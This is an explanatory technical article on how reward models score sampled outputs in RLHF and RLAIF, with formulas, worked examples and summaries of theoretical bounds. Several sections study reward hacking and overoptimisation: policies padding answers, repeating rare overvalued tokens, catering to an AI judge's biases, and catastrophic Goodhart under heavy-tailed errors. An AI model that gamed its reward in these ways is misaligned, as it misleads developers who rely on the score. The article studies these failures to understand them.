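# Reward Models as a Source of Synthetic Training Data in Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback

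## How a reward model turns sampled outputs into training data

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on judgements from another model instead of from people. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants, and uses nearly all of the same techniques. Both methods address the problem that reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every attempt, but nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, even though most people can tell which of two replies is better.

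A reward model gives each sampled output a numerical score. After training on a limited set of judgements, it can score as many new outputs as a developer has the computing power to generate. The scored outputs then serve as training data, in which both the text and the scores are synthetic because models generated them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the loop for simulated robots and Atari games, where a learner needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and it would be too expensive to pay a person to grade all of it. By 2022 OpenAI had applied the loop to language, first to writing summaries and then, with InstructGPT, to following instructions in general.

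### From comparisons to a score

The model under training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each state. A state is the situation in which the policy acts, which for a chatbot is the prompt plus any text already written. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* simplifies this by treating the whole answer as a single action, so that one prompt, one answer and one score make a complete episode. A chatbot's trajectory is just its full answer, while an agent that navigates a website passes through many states, and its trajectory is the full sequence of screens and actions.

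The first step is to collect preference pairs. A developer samples two answers to a prompt, asks a judge which is better, and adds the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer to the dataset. In the 2017 experiments, the judges were contractors who watched two video clips, each a second or two long. They could pick one clip, call a tie or decline to compare, and the researchers discarded the declined pairs.

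The choice of rejected answers in preference pairs limits what a reward model can learn. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if every rejected answer is plainly bad, the data may teach the model about format or when to refuse, but little about subtle factual errors. If the two answers in a pair are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

Next the developer fits the reward model to the pairs. It is usually a language model with one small addition, a layer that takes the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and turns it into a single number. The link between these numbers and the judges' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$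 to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

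Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions agree with the recorded choices as well as they can. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the same gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the judge preferred the other one. The correction to the scores is also about 2.7 times larger in the second case. The network therefore learns most from pairs it has in the wrong order. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the pairs only once, because further passes lead the network to memorise them.

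Under this formula, the loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the labels cannot show that an answer scoring 2 on a tax question is better than one scoring 1.5 on a recipe. The formula also predicts a near-certain preference when the difference is very large, whereas human judges make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time.

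### Four answers to one prompt

Once the reward model exists, it can score new outputs from the policy. Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a developer samples four answers from the policy. Answer A is vague but harmless and scores 0.5. Answer B gives a full and correct method and scores 2.0. Answer C is correct but leaves out a step and scores 1.0. Answer D recommends a hot iron, which would set the stain, and scores −0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge should prefer B to C 73% of the time and B to D 92%.

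The simplest way to use these scores is to keep B and discard the rest. The developer repeats this for thousands of other prompts, then trains the policy to imitate the winning answers, using the same loss as for answers written by people. Practitioners call this rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as one of the field's most widely used and least documented methods, with no standard recipe.

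Training answers can be selected prompt by prompt or from all prompts at once, and the two rules can produce different training sets. Lambert illustrates this with a table of five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt yields five answers with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table yields two answers to one prompt and none to another. The second rule compares scores across prompts, a comparison that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Lambert also recommends training a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen answers as a control. If the copy trained on high-scoring answers does no better, the reward model has added nothing on those prompts.

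Best-of-n sampling uses the same generate-and-score routine without training the policy. The system samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It needs extra computation for every query instead of for a single training run.

Rejection sampling doesn't make use of D being bad. A developer who wants the policy to learn from this can combine B and D into a new preference pair, with B as the winner. No judge has compared these two answers, so the label comes from the reward model. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* uses a similar procedure, in which the reward model labels pairs of sampled responses and the policy then trains on them. The paper keeps an explicit reward model on the grounds that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. The training step can be direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference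 pairs without scoring responses during training. It makes B more likely relative to D, but the pair doesn't record how far apart their scores were or how close C came.

Policy-gradient training uses all four scores. In one common version, the developer first subtracts their average, 0.75, which leaves −0.25 for A, +1.25 for B, +0.25 for C and −1.25 for D. The update then raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its number. The developer samples and scores new answers from the updated policy and repeats the process until the run ends, so the training data changes as the policy does.

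Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

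Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $D$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat of divergence lowers the objective.

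Developers estimate the divergence from sampled answers because they cannot compute it over every possible answer. For each sample, they take the logarithm of its probability under the current policy and subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) computes this log-ratio token by token. An answer that is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy has a log-ratio of 2.3, so the penalty lowers its score by $2.3\beta$. On the first update, the two policies are identical and the penalty is zero. Lambert explains that the penalty is largest where the new policy assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the reference policy, and such text is often garbled or repetitive.

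The objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the ideal policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its score. The wine-stain answers show how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose these four are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives each a 25% chance.

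| Price of drift ($\beta$) | A (score 0.5) | B (score 2.0) | C (score 1.0) | D (score −0.5) | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 32% | 26% | 19% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 13% | 60% | 22% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | under 1% | 98% | 2% | under 1% | 1.28 |

The policy barely changes when the penalty for changing it is high. With a low penalty, it gives answer B almost every time, whether or not B's score of 2.0 is correct. Real language models have too many possible answers to apply the formula directly, so policy-gradient training approximates the result by sampling.

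### Where AI feedback comes in

The judge in this procedure can be a language model instead of a person. A developer gives the model a prompt, two answers and a written instruction about what to prefer, and records its choice. These AI labels take the place of human labels in the dataset. The developer then fits a reward model to them with the same formula and trains the policy as before.

Alternatively, the AI judge can score answers during training. It reads each sampled answer, perhaps with a list of criteria, and returns a grade that is used directly as the reward. This removes the stage of fitting a separate reward model, but the judge has to process every sample in a long run and often writes out its reasoning before giving a grade.

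These routes differ in how many approximations separate the policy's reward from what people want. A reward model trained on AI labels approximates the judge, which in turn approximates people, so errors can enter at either step. Having the judge grade outputs directly removes one approximation, but the policy is then optimized against the judge itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that the reward in RLAIF inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, and that the policy can learn to cater to them.

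Some automatic scores require no judgement. A program can run code against its tests or compare a sum with the answer key. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate regime, with the weakness that checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound working. Where such a check exists, researchers can also compare learned scores with its results.

### Cheaper labels and wider coverage

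Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, claims in its summary of the relevant chapter that synthetic data speeds up the work at a fraction of the human cost and expands coverage. People in the field often make these two claims together, though either could be true without the other. For example, a reward model might reproduce human choices cheaply on familiar prompts but be useless on unfamiliar ones. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, Lambert gives cheaper and faster experiments as a reason synthetic data displaced human data. The claim about coverage needs more explanation than the claim about cost.

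Coverage is the degree to which the labelled data represent the states and outputs that the trained policy will produce. It can fail because the prompts are new. For example, if the judges only compared answers about cooking and travel, the dataset has no labels for answers about a lease dispute. Coverage can also fail on a prompt that is in the dataset. The judges may have compared two three-sentence answers to the question about red wine, but the policy has since started to write a page with headings and a list of products to buy. The dataset then has no comparison between a page like that and a three-sentence answer.

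*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) bases its analysis on the difference between learning only from a preference dataset and learning with a reward model. The first kind of method uses the dataset's prompts and the two recorded answers to each. The second can keep the same prompts but replace the recorded answers with new ones from the current policy. It can also add prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. Such prompts are plentiful, and the paper mentions a public collection of a million typed by real users. InstructGPT took a similar approach in 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, but did not document whether any prompts were used for both.

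A reward model may be able to judge answers on topics its labels did not cover, such as leases, because it began as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text that included them. The labels taught it which of the qualities it could already detect are the ones that judges reward. If judges of recipes preferred specific and correct answers, the model may recognise specific and correct answers about tenancy law too. Li and colleagues state at the outset that they expect a reward model built on a powerful pretrained network to generalise to some degree beyond its data. The case for wider coverage depends entirely on that expectation, and every score outside the labelled region is an extrapolation that could be wrong.

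### When the score and the quality part

Distribution shift is the change between the outputs on which the reward model was trained and those it must score later. A reward model trained on pairs of short emails may agree with human judges on nine emails out of ten but do little better than chance on ten-page reports. Zhao defines the resulting gap as the difference between the reward model's error rate in predicting preferences on the labelled outputs and its error rate on the optimised policy's outputs. In RLHF and RLAIF, training itself causes the shift by changing the answers the policy writes, and the better the training works, the further those answers can move from the labelled ones. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by having people keep comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour and continuing to train the reward model on those comparisons. A pipeline that freezes the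 reward model before reinforcement learning lacks this correction.

Shift alone would make some scores too high and others too low, but selection favours overrated answers over underrated ones. Suppose the four wine-stain answers were equally good and their scores differed only through random error. The developer would still keep the top scorer, which would be the answer whose error raised its score the most. Each of the uses of scored samples favours high scores, so each has this bias.

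Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure. In Zhao's example, judges often prefer a detailed answer to a terse one because the terse one omits an important qualification. Length is therefore a sign of quality in the labelled pairs, and the reward model may learn to treat it as one. The policy then learns to pad its answers, which raises the score but makes the answers less useful. Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any intent, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Lambert mentions a much odder result, in which policies repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens a high value.

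Researchers identify this failure by comparing two measures. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the experiment's standard for true quality, such as grades from careful human judges. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Suppose a developer saves the policy after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates and asks people to grade each version out of ten. The average proxy rewards are 1.0, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.9, while the grades are 6, 7, 6 and 5. Overoptimisation begins after update 200, and the remaining 200 updates make the policy worse.

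Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on held-out examples reveals the problem. An overoptimised policy earns high scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer reliably measure quality. The usual reference is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

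The KL penalty slows the process by keeping the policy near text that the reward model has some chance of scoring correctly. But the penalty for a tenfold rise in an answer's probability is the same whether the answer is an improvement or only exploits the reward model's errors. The developer usually doesn't have the gold reward either, because the reward model was meant to avoid the expense of grading every version by hand. The developer sees only the proxy reward, which is highest for the version after update 400.

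## Theory: what scored samples add and what they cannot fix

How much scored samples improve a policy depends on where its remaining errors come from. Li and colleagues split the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one into error in the reward model and error from having few answers per prompt or few prompts. Extra scored samples reduce the errors from few answers and few prompts, but not the error in the reward model.

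The setting is a contextual bandit, in which every episode has one state, one action and one reward, as when a chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action. The reward error, $\varepsilon_r$, is the largest difference between the score and the true reward for any prompt and answer. The answer error, $\varepsilon_a$, is the most that a policy's average reward on a prompt can differ from an estimate based on a few recorded answers. The prompt error, $\varepsilon_s$, is the most that a policy's average reward over all prompts can differ from its average over the training prompts.

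### Why more samples leave the reward error alone

Write $V(\pi)$ for the true average reward of a policy, $\hat V(\pi)$ for its average score over all prompts, and $\hat V_n(\pi)$ for its average score over the $n$ training prompts. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that training returns, which has the highest average score on the training prompts. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi^*) &\le \hat V(\pi^*)+\varepsilon_r\\
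&\le \hat V_n(\pi^*)+\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_s\\
&\le \hat V_n(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_s\\
&\le \hat V(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s\\
&\le V(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s.
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line holds because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ on the training prompts. Every other line replaces one average with another and adds the largest error this could cause. A method that learns only from the recorded answers needs two more replacements, which add $2\varepsilon_a$.

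Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the errors are 0.10 for the reward model, 0.05 for prompts and 0.20 for answers. The bound on the gap is then 0.70 with recorded answers and 0.30 with answers sampled from the policy. Unlimited prompts would lower it to 0.20, and more sampling could not lower it further. These are upper bounds, so the method with the lower bound will not always produce the better policy. Li and colleagues call their analysis basic because it uses worst-case errors throughout, and they set $\beta$ to 0 in their proof, which removes the KL penalty.

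Only more or better judgements reduce $\varepsilon_r$. Simulations with a known judge show how the attainable gain depends on the number of labels. With AI feedback, more labels bring the reward model closer to the AI judge, which may be wrong. If the judge's valuations differ from people's by up to 0.15, this adds 0.15 to $\varepsilon_r$ and 0.30 to the bound, however many labels the judge produces.

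More sampling reduces the effect of one kind of scoring error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) show in *On Training in Imagination* that random noise with an average of zero leaves the policy-gradient estimate unbiased and adds variance that shrinks as the number of sampled trajectories grows. A judge who occasionally misreads an answer adds this kind of noise. More sampling does not correct a reward model that consistently overrates long answers, because the model overrates the new ones too.

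### Direct preference optimisation and the bandit experiments

To measure what sampling adds, Li and colleagues needed a method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

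Every policy therefore implies a reward function. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. The remaining loss contains only the policy and the reference policy:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

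Suppose the policy is now twice as likely as the reference policy to give the winning answer and half as likely to give the losing one. With $\beta=1$, the implied rewards differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39, and the formula predicts that judges prefer the winner 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until such predictions match the labels. This takes little compute because training doesn't sample or score any answers, but the loss contains no term for answers outside the labelled pairs.

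The simpler experiment had four actions and a state between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues generated 20 preference pairs from a known reward formula and compared three methods. DPO used only the pairs. The second method fitted a reward model to the pairs, then trained the policy on the model's scores for the policy's own actions in the same 20 states. The third did the same but used 200 unlabeled states for policy training. The optimality gap is the best policy's true average reward minus the trained policy's. Under the reward formula, the best policy averages about 1.86 and random choice about 0.66.

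| Experiment | DPO | Sampled answers added | New prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model use different features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| Linear, both use the same features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Neural networks | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 |

Features are the numerical properties of a state and action that a model combines into its output. In the first row, the policy had less suitable features than the reward model, and sampled answers removed 42% of the gap. New prompts then removed only 5% of the remaining gap. When both models had the same good features, all the gaps were small, but sampling still helped.

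The neural version had 50 preference pairs, states made of 50 numbers, and ten actions. New prompts mattered much more here, removing 43% of the gap that remained after sampling answers. Most of this reduction came from the first 100 unlabelled states, which brought the gap to 0.1967. Raising the number to 500 brought it only to 0.1855.

Plots of the learned policies in the linear case show that DPO came close to the best policy in states near the labelled ones, while the methods with a reward model tended to do better elsewhere. This is direct evidence that scored samples can extend what a policy learns beyond the labelled states, though under favourable conditions. The unlabelled states came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the linear reward model had the correct features from the start. The results don't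 show how a reward model would handle an entirely new subject.

A separate reward model can also do harm. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares training with a reward model to DPO in cases where the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent the right answer. When only the policy is too limited, training with the reward model does at least as well as DPO. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO can still find the best policy, while a policy trained on the faulty scores may miss it. When both models are adequate and data is unlimited, the methods perform equally well. With limited data, the paper finds that DPO needs more labels.

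### Global and local coverage

A bound based on the reward model's average error on the labelled answers is more useful than one based on its largest error over all possible answers, because any reward model will be badly wrong about some strange text. Such a bound limits how much the average error can grow when the policy changes. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for DPO and for training with a reward model. They assume that the labelled answers come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A ratio of 50 means that the new policy is 50 times as likely as the reference policy to give that answer.

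Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every policy and answer. Since a policy may put all its probability on a single answer, the reference policy must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least that large. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

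Song and colleagues use an example with three answers to prove that DPO needs global coverage. Both the reference policy and the best policy produce only the first two answers. Suppose DPO returns a policy whose implied reward is 0.05 too low on both, a mean squared error of just 0.0025. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. The two probabilities then add up to 61%, and the other 39% goes to the third answer, which no judge has seen. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy never gives that answer. The proof shows only that DPO can return such a policy.

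Training with a reward model avoids this outcome by measuring the divergence on the policy's own answers. If the policy began to give the third answer, the penalty would register it. Song and colleagues show that the divergence then has a limit, provided that every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must achieve at least as high an objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. The gain in average score can't exceed $2R'$, so $\beta$ times the divergence can't exceed it either:

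$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Local coverage up to that divergence is then enough to bound the loss in true performance by a multiple of the coverage constant times the root-mean-square reward error. The condition on scores is necessary because a reward model that gave the third answer an unlimited score could overcome any penalty. However, developers commonly clip or normalise scores.

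Song and colleagues note that their result is weakened because KL divergence is an average over answers, so a limit on it can still permit an extreme ratio on one answer. They calculate that the ratio can be as large as $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\pi(y\mid x)}$. If the policy gives an answer 10% of the time, a divergence of 2 nats allows a ratio of $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion. The local coverage constant is therefore always finite, but it may be too large for the result to guarantee anything useful.

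Song and colleagues also tested how much sampling helps without scores. Their method, HyPO, trains on the labelled pairs with DPO and uses fresh answers from the policy only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. The divergence was 49 nats with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Part of the benefit of sampling therefore comes from limiting this divergence, which doesn't require a reward model. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function may generalise better than their theory captures.

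### A rare answer with a large error

A reward model's small average error can become large when training changes the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores that answer 5 points too high but scores every other answer correctly. The mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is $25/10{,}000=0.0025$, which looks excellent. If training leads the policy to give the bad answer every time, the average error is 5, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats.

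Whether the policy makes this move depends on $\beta$. If all the answers are in fact equally good, the exact solution gives the following result.

| $\beta$ | How often the policy gives the overrated answer | Average error in the score | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 9.2 |

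Halving the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 raises the policy's probability of giving the bad answer from almost zero to two in three. A developer who tested the reward model on 1,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 90% chance of never seeing that answer.

A better way of using the scores can't remove the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a lower limit for every method that selects answers using an imperfect reward model. They define the coverage of a good policy $\pi^*$ as

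$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

For any method, there is a case in which its answers fall short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's answers. With $C=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.0025$, the shortfall is 1.25. More computing power doesn't help, because a rare answer with a high score may be excellent or overrated, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

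### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example above, the policy had to move 9.2 nats to do the most damage, so a strict enough limit on KL divergence would have prevented it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe errors for which even a strict limit fails. They treat the score as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare among the reference policy's answers. The error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, if the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed, as stock-market returns are, if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential.

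Suppose the chance that a reference policy's answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

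In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the policy's answers stay the same, so its true quality hardly changes while its average score can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist, and think training would more likely increase the score and the divergence together. Restricting scores to a fixed range also prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

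They also prove a theorem for the opposite case. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which suggests light tails. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. A stronger search might find better strings.

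Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence condition is the weak point. They suspect that errors and quality depend on each other, and experiments had already found overoptimisation in reward models of the kind whose tails look light. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all other answers exactly right. About one answer in a billion then has a true quality of 6 or more, while more than one in 200 ordinary answers has an error above 5. Almost every answer that scores 6 is therefore an overrated ordinary one, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality.

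### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

One response is to distrust high scores that rest on little evidence, a principle known as pessimism. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, develop it for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Ordinary fitting produces the single set of weights that best explains the labels, and the policy then picks the action with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action bandit in which this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains.

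Their pessimistic version keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels. It rates each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these sets gives it, then chooses the policy with the highest rating. In the same four-action bandit, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the loss.

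Suppose answer B about the wine stain scores 2.0, with a margin of error of 0.2 because judges have compared many similar answers. A page-long answer of a kind that judges have rarely compared scores 2.6, with a margin of 1.5. Ordinary selection picks the long answer for its higher score, but pessimistic selection first subtracts each margin, which leaves 1.8 for B and 1.1 for the long answer, and so picks B.

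The long answer might really be the better one, but pessimism discounts it because the labels don't cover it. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires the labels to cover the features of the best policy's answers. As a result, pessimism loses some of the wider coverage that motivates scoring new samples. Finding every plausible reward function is also impractical when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, and other researchers use ensembles of reward models.

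Best-of-n sampling has only one safeguard, the number of samples. In the example of the rare answer, the bad answer appears among 10 samples 0.1% of the time and among 10,000 samples 63% of the time, and it wins whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the loss relative to a good policy is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

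where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term falls with $n$ because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with $n$. The best number of samples depends on the coverage and the reward error for each prompt, neither of which a developer normally knows.

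Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios and so punishes extreme ratios more heavily. The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as with the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.25, the KL solution multiplies the overrated answer's probability by almost 10,000 and makes it nearly certain. The chi-squared solution multiplies it by about 21, so the policy gives that answer 0.2% of the time. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the example shows why rare answers are less dangerous under the chi-squared penalty. However, if the rare answer really were 5 points better, the chi-squared policy would miss most of that benefit.

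Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using up to 8,192 samples per problem from the model Phi-3-Mini. The pessimistic method's main advantage in this test was protection against a poor reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model without selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method's 12.0% and 12.4%. The comparison favours the pessimistic method because the researchers picked the best coefficient for it.

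### Bounds from 2026

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's measured and true performance. Measured performance is the average score minus the KL penalty on a finite set of prompts and sampled answers. The bound is the sum of a sampling error, a reward shift error, and an error from capping extreme log-ratios, which developers often do when they estimate the penalty.

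More samples shrink only the sampling error. The larger part of that error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, even with unlimited answers to each prompt. If every answer takes the same compute, the bound is lowest with one answer per prompt and as many prompts as possible. In practice, a model has to process the prompt before writing anything, and further answers can reuse that work. If processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing an answer, four answers per prompt is best under Tang and colleagues' formula.

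The reward shift error is at most the root mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is the square root of the average squared ratio between how often an output occurs under the trained policy and how often it occurred in the training data. For the rare answer, the average squared ratio is $10{,}000^2/10{,}000=10{,}000$, so the coefficient is 100. Multiplying this by the root mean squared error of 0.05 gives exactly 5, so the bound can't be any tighter without further assumptions about the errors.

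The coefficient is at most the product of one factor for new prompts and another for new answers. If questions about leases make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of the prompts the policy receives in use, and other prompts keep their relative frequencies, the factor for prompts is about 2.6. If the labelled data contain no lease questions, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A reward model might still score those answers accurately because of its pretraining, but this theorem doesn't show that it will.

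Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, obtain a more favourable result from stronger assumptions. They show that the gap to the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of prompts $n$, even if the training prompts don't cover every combination of features, provided the uncovered remainder shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. They also assume that the learner has access to the true reward of every answer and that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result therefore explains how a policy can generalise from a limited set of prompts, but it doesn't account for the error of a learned reward model.

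### Assumptions that real reward models may not meet

All of these theorems assume that each answer has a true reward. Zhu et al. and Song et al., who analyse learning from comparisons, also assume that judges choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to longer rankings. Song et al. note that this rules out cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so more labels can't reduce the resulting error to zero. A group of judges can produce a cycle even if each judge is consistent, because a different majority may decide each pair.

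The bounds also depend on quantities that a developer can't observe. Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels don't normally reveal the mean squared error against the true reward. The labels determine only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, though Song and colleagues show that accurate differences are enough for their own bounds. The coverage coefficient is usually finite in principle, because language models give almost every string some tiny probability, but it can be so large that the bound exceeds the range of possible rewards.

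Fixed features are another simplification. Zhu and colleagues assume them for their main results, as do Li, Yi and colleagues, who warn that their bounds may miss risks from complex, non-linear preferences. A real reward model changes its features as it trains on the labels. If it learns to treat length as a sign of quality, the resulting error affects long answers on every subject. Bounds that assume fixed features do not measure how likely this is.

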